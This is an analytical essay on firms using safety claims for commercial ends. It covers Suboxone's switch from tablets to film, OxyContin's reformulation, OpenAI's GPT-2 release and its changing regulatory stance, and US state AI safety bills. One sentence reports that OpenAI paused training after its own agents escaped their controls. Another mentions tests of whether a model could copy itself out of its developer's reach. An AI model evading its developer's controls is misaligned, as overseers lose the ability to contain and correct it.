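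Before the FDA can approve a generic copy of a drug whose maker has stopped selling it, the agency must decide whether the maker withdrew the drug for reasons of safety or effectiveness, as the FDA's *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (2013) explains. If so, the FDA removes the original from its list of approved drugs and nobody can use it as a reference. Otherwise, copies can go ahead. A company can therefore shut out copies by persuading the FDA that its own product was too dangerous to sell.

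Giving up the old product costs little at that point. Generics usually take more than 80 percent of a brand's sales within six months, often at discounts of 85 percent or more, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) against Suboxone's maker. This happens because state laws allow or require pharmacists to hand out the generic when a doctor prescribes the brand. But the two must come in the same form, so a pharmacist can't fill a prescription for a film with a tablet.

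Suppose a tablet earns $700 million a year and generics take 80 percent of its sales, leaving the company $140 million. If the company moves 85 percent of its patients to a patented film at the same price before generics arrive, generics can compete only for the remaining $105 million. They take 80 percent of that, or $84 million, and the company keeps $616 million.

### Suboxone's move from tablets to film

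Suboxone combines buprenorphine, an opioid that eases withdrawal, with naloxone, which discourages people from injecting it. Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals, part of a British consumer-goods group until it became the independent company Indivior, won approval for the tablets in 2002. The tablets had no patent protection, but the FDA had granted them seven years without generic competition. That period ended in October 2009, when the tablets were earning more than $700 million a year.

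The danger Reckitt later described was real. Buprenorphine can stop a small child's breathing, and in December 2006 outside experts told the company that nearly a third of the cases reported to poison centres involved children under six. Reckitt began adding safe-storage advice to its materials for doctors and patients before anyone required it to. The FDA later drew on those materials when it wrote compulsory warnings.

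In October 2008, a year before its protection ended, Reckitt applied to sell Suboxone as a film, with each strip in its own child-resistant pouch. The FDA approved the film in August 2010, and Reckitt listed a patent on it that would last until 2023. The FTC alleged that the company then raised the price of the tablets, sold the film for less even though it cost more to make, and told doctors that the film was safer around children. By September 2012 the film had 70 percent of the Suboxone market, according to the consumer group Public Citizen.

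That month Reckitt told the FDA that it would stop selling the tablets within six months because of the danger to children. A week later it filed a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone may make. It asked the FDA to refuse any buprenorphine treatment for addiction that lacked child-resistant single-dose packaging and an education programme comparable to its own. It also asked the agency not to approve any copies of Suboxone tablets until it had decided whether Reckitt was withdrawing the originals for safety reasons.

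Reckitt's main evidence was a study it had commissioned of 2,380 cases in which young children had accidentally taken the drug between late 2009 and early 2012:

| Product | Packaging | Cases per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Suboxone tablets | Loose in a bottle | 6.25 |
| Tablets with buprenorphine alone | Loose in a bottle | 2.51 |
| Suboxone film | Single-dose pouches | 0.71 |

The rate for Suboxone tablets was almost nine times the rate for the film, and Reckitt attributed much of the difference to the film's pouches. But both kinds of tablet came in bottles, and one had two and a half times the rate of the other, which packaging can't explain. Something else about the patients, the prescriptions or the reporting must have differed, and could have differed for the film as well.

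### Why the FDA refused

The FDA denied the petition on 22 February 2013, 150 days after receiving it, the longest the law allowed. The denial letter is an exhibit to the FTC's *Petition of the Federal Trade Commission for an Order* (2014).

The FDA agreed that accidental exposures had been falling since about 2011 but could not tell why. New warnings, patient guides and counselling rules had been introduced around the same time as the film. Reckitt's own study included the caveat that its case reports held too little information about packaging or education to support firm conclusions. FDA staff also searched emergency-department records, side-effect reports and the experience of foreign regulators, but still could not determine the cause.

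They also examined how single-dose packaging would work. A child who tears open a pouch gets one dose instead of a bottleful. But of the 187 case reports they read, 131 recorded how much the child had swallowed, and in 112 of those it was one tablet or strip, or less. Patients often split their doses and saved the remainder, or took the drug out of its packaging altogether, and a pouch can't keep a child from a half-tablet left on a table. This is a good reply to the claim that pouches prevent large overdoses, but a weaker one to the claim that they stop a child from getting any of the drug at all. The FDA accepted that pouches might add some protection and referred that question to the agency that sets standards for child-resistant packaging.

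In its letter, the FDA then discussed the company's behaviour. Reckitt had known of rising exposures through early 2010 and of a child's death that June, but it kept selling the tablets in bottles for more than two years. In August 2012, a month before the petition, it told the FDA that its safety programme was working and needed no changes. It also had information about when generics were likely to arrive, because it had been negotiating with their makers over a shared safety programme. The FDA wrote that the timing of the withdrawal "cannot be ignored". Reckitt already sold buprenorphine tablets in single-dose packaging outside the United States. It said that technical difficulties had prevented it from doing so in America, but this less restrictive remedy plainly existed.

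The FDA approved two generic versions of the tablets the same day. It referred the matter to the FTC rather than use its power to dismiss petitions filed mainly to cause delay, which covers only petitions that raise no valid scientific or regulatory issue on their face. Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals (2013) said it was disappointed. In June, after Reckitt had stopped distributing the tablets, the FDA formally confirmed that safety had not required their withdrawal.

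The refusal came too late to undo most of the company's gains. When the generic tablets reached pharmacies in March 2013, doctors were writing 85 percent of Suboxone prescriptions for the film, according to the FTC. Like AT&T with its connecting device, the company could profit from its claim of danger while officials were still considering it.

### What the company admitted

In April 2019 a federal grand jury indicted Indivior. The indictment, as quoted in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Obtains $1.4 Billion*, alleged that executives had known the main reason for withdrawing the tablets was to delay generics. Its former parent, Reckitt Benckiser Group, settled that July for $1.4 billion and told the Associated Press (2019) that it had "acted lawfully at all times". Indivior and its subsidiaries settled a year later for $600 million, made up of $289 million in criminal penalties,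 $300 million for civil claims and $10 million to the FTC.

Despite these sums, the guilty plea was narrow. A subsidiary, Indivior Solutions, pleaded guilty to one felony count of false statements relating to health care. It admitted that in October 2012 it had sent false data to MassHealth, the Massachusetts Medicaid programme, which pays for poor people's medical care. The data wrongly showed that Suboxone film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children of any buprenorphine drug in the state. The Department of Justice's *Indivior Solutions Pleads Guilty To Felony Charge* lists the FDA petition under the civil settlement, whose claims remained "allegations only". Indivior therefore never admitted that it had lied to the FDA or that its reason for withdrawing the tablets was false.

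Two executives were also convicted over the Massachusetts data. The former chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, received six months in prison. The medical director, Tim Baxter, had signed the FDA petition, but prosecutors charged him with failing to stop an employee he supervised from misleading MassHealth, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Medical Director of Suboxone Manufacturer Indivior Sentenced*.

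The two agencies responded very differently to similar claims made within weeks of each other. The FDA had case reports and reviewers of its own, and it spent five months checking the company's account. MassHealth received false local figures and soon afterwards agreed to pay for the film for patients with children under six. The timing doesn't prove that the figures caused the decision, but the company sent them to get broader coverage.

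The FTC's settlement required payment and also restricted the tactics Indivior had used. If Indivior petitions the FDA again, it must tell the FTC and give both agencies all the relevant data. It also may not withdraw an older drug, or otherwise put it at a disadvantage, once it has approval for a new one with the same active ingredient.

### The harder OxyContin pill

An OxyContin pill holds many hours' worth of the opioid oxycodone and releases it slowly. People who wanted a faster and stronger effect crushed the original pill and snorted the powder, or dissolved and injected it. Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin in the 1990s, and in 2007 an affiliate pleaded guilty to marketing it as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other opioids.

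In April 2010 the FDA approved a version of OxyContin that was harder to crush and turned to gel in water. Purdue Pharma stopped shipping the original that August. Generic companies soon petitioned for a ruling that the original had not been withdrawn for safety reasons, which would leave them free to copy it. Purdue argued in its own 2012 petition that the original had been "safe and effective when taken as directed", but had been withdrawn for safety reasons because so many people did not take it as directed.

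The FDA agreed on 16 April 2013. *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms* (Karst, 2013) notes that a patent on OxyContin was due to expire the same day. The timing has an ordinary explanation, though it looks damning. The petitions had been waiting since 2010, and once the patent expired the FDA could no longer put off deciding whether to allow copies.

The FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) relied mostly on direct comparisons of the original and reformulated pills. The new pill resisted crushing, breaking and dissolving with a range of tools and solvents. Recreational users who had snorted drugs liked it less when it was finely crushed. The FDA concluded that the new design should make injection difficult and reduce snorting. There was less evidence from outside the laboratory, and the agency wrote that studies of actual abuse "suggest, but do not confirm"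 a decline in snorting and injecting. Since both pills relieved pain equally well and the original was easier to abuse, the FDA held that the original's benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

Purdue got two kinds of official validation that day: a finding that barred generic copies of the original OxyContin, and a new label that let the company describe the tests of the replacement to doctors. Purdue Pharma (2013) said it was "gratified". Rivals could still try to bring out a long-acting oxycodone pill by a separate, more expensive route (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, *Purdue's NDA for OxyContin Formally Withdrawn*, 2013). Patients who had always swallowed their pills whole lost the prospect of a cheap copy and gained nothing for themselves, though their households may have become safer.

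### From OxyContin to heroin

The FDA had compared the old pill with the new one, but people addicted to OxyContin could also switch to other opioids. *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (Theodore Cicero and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 36 to 13 percent within two years of the reformulation. But among those who had tried both versions, about a quarter had found a way around the new design, and two thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. The paper appeared nine months before the FDA's ruling, which does not discuss switching.

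*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) tried to measure the consequences across the country. Purdue replaced the pill everywhere at once, which left no untouched region to use as a control. The paper instead used national surveys to compare states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen fastest after 2010 in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common, even among states with similar misuse of other painkillers.

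They found that misuse of OxyContin fell most in those states, and that heroin deaths rose faster there than elsewhere soon after the new pill arrived. They estimated that the change accounted for as much as 80 percent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010, and found little sign that it had reduced overdose deaths overall. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used different methods and reached a similar result. Heroin deaths began to climb within about a month, and each death that the new pill prevented was matched by one from heroin.

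The 80 percent figure is an upper estimate and depends on the assumption that nothing else affected high-misuse states more at the same time. Heroin was becoming easier to get in parts of the country, and some states were closing clinics that sold pills to almost anyone. But rival explanations don't easily account for the sudden change in the second half of 2010, and the treatment survey recorded people making the switch that the economists inferred from death records. It seems safe to say that the new pill led many people to switch to heroin, though the number is less certain.

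The FDA had required Purdue to keep studying the new pill, and in September 2020 the agency presented the results to a panel of outside advisers. Its reviewers thought the new design had reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin. They did not find convincing evidence that it had reduced overdoses, which could still happen if people swallowed too many pills. Most of the advisers agreed with both conclusions.

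This evidence does not show that the 2013 ruling was a mistake. Purdue had replaced the pill nearly three years earlier, so the ruling did not cause the first wave of switching. It decided whether cheap, crushable copies would return to a country that by then had more heroin users. If the copies had been allowed, some of those users might have gone back to pills of known strength, which would probably have been safer for them, while other people might have started on the pills and moved to heroin later. Studies of the 2010 reformulation can't show which effect would have been larger. They do show that the April 2013 finding, though good evidence that one pill was harder to crush than another, was no evidence that the harder pill would save lives.

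### Why one claim succeeded

Purdue acted more consistently with its safety claim than Reckitt did. It stopped shipping its old pill four months after the new one was approved and 32 months before the patent expired, while Reckitt kept selling its tablets for two and a half years after the film's approval. Purdue's early switch made its claim easier to believe, but it is weak evidence of the company's motive, because a company that only wanted to move every patient to the new product before generics arrived would also have switched early.

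The better explanation is that the FDA could test the claim about OxyContin but not the one about Suboxone. Laboratory staff can try to crush both the original and the reformulated OxyContin pills. Nobody could run a comparable test on Suboxone, because the supposed benefit depended on what families did with the packaging at home, and the warnings had changed along with the product. The evidence of real-world results was about equally uncertain for both claims, yet the FDA drew opposite conclusions from it. It held that labels and education were enough to protect children from Suboxone, but it ruled against the original OxyContin pill despite a similar programme approved in July 2012. The distinction is defensible, since a warning may influence a careless parent but will not stop someone determined to crush a pill. But the FDA was also under pressure to act on opioid abuse. Prescription opioids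 had been involved in 16,651 overdose deaths in 2010, and both the White House and Congress had told the agency to encourage pills that were harder to abuse. The OxyContin ruling is therefore difficult to call capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the FDA had its own public-interest reasons for wanting what Purdue wanted.

A third drug helps separate the evidence from the motive. The manufacturer Endo had also replaced an opioid painkiller, Opana ER, with a version that was harder to crush, and asked the FDA to find that the original had been unsafe. The agency refused in May 2013 and confirmed its decision that June in *Determination That Opana ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013). Endo's commercial interest was much the same as Purdue's, but its new pill had done worse in testing. The FDA found that people could still readily prepare it for injection, and one study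 raised the possibility that a larger share of abusers were injecting the new version than had injected the old. The comparison is imperfect because generic copies of the original Opana ER were already on sale, as RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Decision Permitting Sale* observed. A ruling for Endo would therefore have taken products away from patients, whereas a ruling for Purdue only kept generics from entering the market.

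The FDA's doubts about Endo's pill proved justified. In 2015 rural Indiana had an HIV outbreak among people who were injecting the new version, and in 2017 the agency asked Endo to take it off the market.

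## OpenAI from the withheld GPT-2 to the call for licences

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it had built GPT-2, a program that writes text, and would not publish the full version because people might misuse it. There was no agency like the FDA to check the claim. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory with no products for sale. By 2023 it was selling the world's best-known chatbot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and in September 2026 the company called for mandatory national rules. OpenAI's leaders expressed fear of AI throughout, but their requests changed more with the company's commercial position than with the evidence of danger.

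### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. Three of the announcement's seven authors, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

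OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2 was more modest than its reputation suggests. The company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It asked governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI, but did not ask for restrictions on anyone else.

OpenAI also demonstrated the withheld model to selected journalists. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some critics called this a publicity stunt and that many academic researchers thought the risk overblown. But The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people would misuse their models.

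OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

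By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University then published a full-sized copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google supplied, and that the students had no previous experience with language models. A student in Munich also built a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. The delay had therefore gained some time, as OpenAI intended, but only about six months.

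When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been watching forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that some users had discussed misusing GPT-2, but showed little technical understanding and no sign of being able to carry out their plans. They attributed this discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning had apparently led some people to consider misusing the model. They concluded that threats from less skilled users were "not as immediate as we previously thought", but added that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

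This is limited evidence that the full model was harmless, because very few people had it for most of those nine months. But OpenAI lowered its estimate of the danger when the evidence came in, and said so. It had named specific misuses and looked for them, which makes the GPT-2 warning easier to check than most later ones. In 2022, after two years of selling access to a larger model, the company reported that misuse was often different from what it had feared most. It had worried about political disinformation but found people advertising dubious medical products.

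### The money that arrived the same year

On 11 March 2019, 25 days after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit, which kept control. The company said it would concentrate on new technology and "not commercial products". On 22 July Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI now planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

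The available evidence connects Microsoft's investment in OpenAI with what GPT-2 could do. Wink (2025), in notes on the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, writes that a demonstration of GPT-2 was enough for Bill Gates to approve the investment. In a June 2019 email, released in the government's antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Gates and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training large models. He wrote that he had begun to take the leading laboratories seriously when they built language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate. Neither Wink nor Scott says that withholding GPT-2 attracted the money. The timing invites suspicion, and the publicity may have helped, but nobody has produced a document showing that it did.

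OpenAI had no sales to lose by holding GPT-2 back, so its decision scores low on the test of cost. But it gave the model away four months after Microsoft's investment, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to keep it as an asset. The incentives changed in June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor that it ran on its own computers. It said that the revenue would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. Both reasons were sound, but a company can't charge much for a model that everyone can download, so it is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's secrecy from then on was for safety.

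### The licensing agency

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability. The agency could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (quoted in Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Altman also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control.

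Only developers whose models passed a threshold would need a licence. Altman said the threshold would be easiest to set by the amount of computing used in training, but he preferred to base it on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Models below the threshold would face lighter rules, because he did not want to stop startups, individual researchers or the open-source community. On X that month he wrote that "regulatory capture is bad".

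The exemption addresses the complaint that licences would crush small companies, but only while their models remain weak. A startup would need a licence once its model could compete with OpenAI's best, and so would anyone who wanted to publish the weights of such a model. If the danger begins at that level of capability, a safety rule should apply there. The threshold is therefore consistent with both a sincere proposal and a self-serving one, and telling them apart depends on the conditions for getting a licence, which Altman left largely open.

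Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of OpenAI who also testified that day, favoured an agency but warned that badly designed rules might keep out small companies while achieving little else. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, wanted to regulate risky uses of AI through existing agencies. IBM was also a large incumbent, so not every company that could afford compliance wanted licences.

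Congress did not pass a licensing law, so OpenAI's call for one placed no burden on the company. Philip Morris may similarly have risked little by endorsing a tobacco bill it expected to fail.

### What OpenAI asked of the European Union

In June 2023 TIME published documents, obtained under freedom-of-information rules, about OpenAI's dealings with the European Union over the AI Act. They included a white paper that the company had sent to officials in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft law imposed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI objected to several clauses that might have put its products in that group.

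| Clause in the drafts | What OpenAI asked for | What the Act of 2024 did |
|---|---|---|
| A maker of general-purpose AI could avoid high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had reason to think people might misuse the system | Remove the exception, and exempt makers that rule out high-risk uses, assess misuse periodically and take reasonable precautions | Created separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful |
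| Systems would count as high-risk if they wrote text that falsely appeared human, or made deceptive audio or video of real people | Rely on the duty to disclose that content is artificial | Required disclosure and left these systems off the high-risk list |
| Makers had to have a high-risk system assessed again after any "substantial modification" | Exempt changes made for safety, unless the maker expected them to do harm | Exempted changes planned at the first assessment, but not safety changes in general |

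OpenAI had a good argument about misuse. Under the draft, a company that investigated how people might abuse its system would then have reason to expect abuse and so lose its exemption, while a company that never looked would keep it. But the proposed replacement closely matched OpenAI's practice. The company could review customers and block abuse because GPT-3 ran on its own computers. A developer that had published its model's weights could do neither, and would have struggled to show that it had taken precautions.

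The request about deceptive text is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's warnings in 2019, when it withheld a model partly because readers might mistake its output for real news. In 2022 it argued that a clause aimed at the same problem was unnecessary because its customers had to tell people that they were dealing with AI. The company had learned more about misuse by then, and a high-risk label for every capable text generator would have been very broad, but the company had also begun to sell such a generator.

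Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* reports TIME's finding that amendments OpenAI had proposed appeared in the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023. This doesn't show that OpenAI caused the changes, since the US government had also argued in October 2022 that risk-management duties for every maker of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome", and Google and Microsoft lobbied in the same direction. OpenAI told TIME that European policymakers had asked for its views.

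OpenAI could have held both positions honestly. It had told the Europeans that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, and Altman's threshold would have exempted a model that weak. But in both places it favoured light rules for the products it was selling and strict rules for more powerful models. According to International Business Times, a Commission official told TIME that OpenAI had worried about "overregulation" and "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Eight days after asking the Senate for licences, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would "cease operating" there if it couldn't. He withdrew the remark within two days.

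### From licences to "disastrous" and back to mandatory rules

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. He asked for a single light federal framework and said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In his opening statement two years earlier, he had suggested licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of models above a threshold. The two statements conflict, because an agency that licenses a release must be able to refuse it.

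A fall in the danger can't explain the change. In February 2025 OpenAI had written in its safety report on a research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. In 2023 Altman had suggested a model's ability to help create biological agents as a threshold for licensing, so by OpenAI's own account its models were approaching the point where he had wanted the agency to step in.

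Politics had changed more. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. If foreign developers can build equally dangerous models, licensing only American developers gives less protection and puts them at a greater disadvantage. OpenAI could reasonably have changed its mind for that reason, though the same facts also gave it a stronger commercial interest in avoiding delay. In 2024 it had already opposed a California safety bill that did not require a licence.

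On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. The company had already paused some training after its own agents escaped their controls, so the request followed new evidence of danger. States were also passing their own AI laws, and a company that operates nationally usually prefers one set of rules to many, as Philip Morris did. Mandatory rules do not have to include approval before release, so the request alone did not return OpenAI to its 2023 position.

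### What the founders wrote in private

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, first sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. The dispute made many of the founders' emails public. At first, both sides chose which ones to publish, so that selection calls for the same caution as Litton's papers from AT&T.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, made the clearest statement about secrecy on 2 January 2016, while discussing an essay that asked whether publishing everything might help an unscrupulous group build unsafe AI. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the technology advanced. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the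 time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

This email argues for secrecy on grounds of safety and for openness on grounds of self-interest, whereas critics of GPT-2 suspected that the secrecy was self-interested. It dates from three years before the GPT-2 announcement, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, so the company did not invent its safety case for withholding research to impress Microsoft. But the email casts doubt on OpenAI's candour about openness, because three weeks earlier the founders had announced that their researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" without mentioning that they might later want them to publish less.

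By early 2018, there was a competitive argument for secrecy at OpenAI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, wrote in an email that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google. He argued that continuing to publish would help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance at scale. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders and called it exactly right. In March 2023, OpenAI left the size and training data of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the moment.

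The emails are also relevant to Altman's appeals for regulation. In May 2015, when he first proposed the laboratory to Musk, he wrote that they would "aggressively support all regulation". He had no AI company to protect then, but he wanted Musk's help, and Musk was already known for warning about AI, so Altman may have written this partly to appeal to him.

The record for the 2026 trial added evidence mostly about money. In January the court released private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, while the founders were arguing over whether to create a for-profit company. He asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that if they told Musk they were committed to the non-profit and changed its form three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had taken the notes out of context. The notes are good evidence that at least one founder thought about personal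 wealth and about misleading a partner. Nothing in them suggests that he thought the dangers of AI were invented, and the founders were debating the company's structure more than a year before GPT-2.

### Opportunism or revision

The disclosed correspondence suggests that OpenAI's leaders took the danger seriously in private, which is not what one would expect if the company had been purely opportunistic. But learning more about the risks can't alone explain how its requests changed, because it wanted less oversight in 2025, when its own tests were becoming more worrying. The GPT-2 release is the best evidence of honest revision, because the company looked for the harm it had predicted, found little and released the model.

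OpenAI later changed its account of the GPT-2 release. In March 2025, two months before Altman spoke against approval, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and once led policy research at the company, wrote on X that "none of it" had rested on that expectation. Nolan reports that Brundage feared the company was preparing to treat concerns as alarmist unless someone could prove imminent danger. The 2019 announcement supports Brundage's account of the decision. It discusses fake news, spam and how researchers should publish, and presents the decision as a trial run for more capable models.

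OpenAI has behaved much as a company would if its interests shaped its beliefs. The leaders of such a company would keep their original fear of AI, but the precautions they considered reasonable would change as the business grew. Deliberate strategy is also possible, particularly behind the statements of 2023 and 2025, since most of the private papers now public date from before ChatGPT. Internal messages about why Altman proposed a licensing agency, and why he later stopped proposing one, would be better evidence than anything the founders wrote in 2016.

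## AI laws that the developers supported, opposed and drafted

A company's reasons for wanting a law may appear only in its internal messages, but anyone can compare its public statements with the text of a bill. Anthropic supported more regulation than its main competitors did in the AI safety bills that American lawmakers considered between 2024 and 2026, but it also asked for weaker enforcement in 2024 and again in 2026. The laws that passed cost small and large companies very little, and the low cost to large companies is a better reason to criticize them than the burden on small ones.

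### The state bills

Most of these bills cover developers based on the amount of computing used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Some bills add a revenue or spending test.

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, effective in 2027 |
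| Threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Final version close to SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
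| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious approval | Endorsed it | Criticised the first version, supported the final one |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Supported the final version |
| Google and Meta | Opposed | Trade groups representing the industry opposed it | Trade groups representing the industry opposed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies | Opposed | Criticised it | Helped fund a campaign against its sponsor |

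California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this was an argument for a broader law. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and applies its main duties to fewer companies.

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained on X that it could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's author, Alex Bores, replied that much of the thread was misleading. The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, which supports Bores on small companies. Clark's point about the fines was stronger, since they could reach $30 million for a repeated violation. The governor negotiated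 changes that cut the maximum to $3 million and brought the law closer to California's.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus in Illinois's SB 315 and the laws of California and New York. All three focus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. None of them creates the kind of licensing that Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023.

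Two other California bills, which legislators took up again in 2026, deal with the people who inspect AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. A developer could support SB 813 for the legal protection alone. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, so its burden would fall mainly on auditors.

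### What Anthropic changed in SB 1047

In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, offering to support the bill if he amended it. Its main requests were these:

| Request | Effect on the bill | Result in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit lawsuits before any harm to cases where a developer had no safety plan, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk | Weaker | Partly accepted: the attorney general could still seek a court order before harm, but penalties became harder to obtain |
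| Abolish the proposed state agency for frontier models | Weaker | Accepted |
| After a catastrophe, let courts consider the quality of the developer's safety plan | Stronger incentive to write a good plan | Accepted in substance |
| Drop the duty of cloud companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power | Weaker | Rejected |

Anthropic also wanted to narrow the protection for whistleblowers. It argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write detailed rules, and that officials who tried might require the wrong precautions. It preferred that each company write its own plan and be held responsible if the plan failed.

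Relying on the threat of lawsuits leaves a serious gap for catastrophes. A company worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion in damage can pay for at most a tenth of it before going bankrupt, so the threat gives it too little reason to prevent the other nine tenths. Acting before harm occurs is therefore most useful for the dangers Anthropic said it feared most. But a state agency with a small staff might have approved bad safety plans and given the public false confidence.

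Together, the requests weakened the bill and made it more acceptable to Anthropic. In August the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Anthropic's break with them is hard to explain if it only wanted to avoid regulation, but it largely fits a company that wanted a mild law and a reputation for supporting regulation.

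When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that it would prefer federal rules, but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among those with similar approaches. By its own account, Anthropic would pay almost nothing extra to comply, so its endorsement scores low on the test of cost. The law still has some value, because a company that must publish its safety promises and faces fines for breaking them can't quietly abandon them when a competitor catches up.

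### Who pays under a $500 million threshold

Anthropic also praised SB 53 for exempting startups and smaller companies, but the exemption is only partial. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its revenue, must publish basic information about the model, report serious incidents and avoid punishing whistleblowers. Only developers that, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state.

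The law doesn't set a price for this work, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the basic duties take two employees and the full duties take ten, at $400,000 a year per employee.

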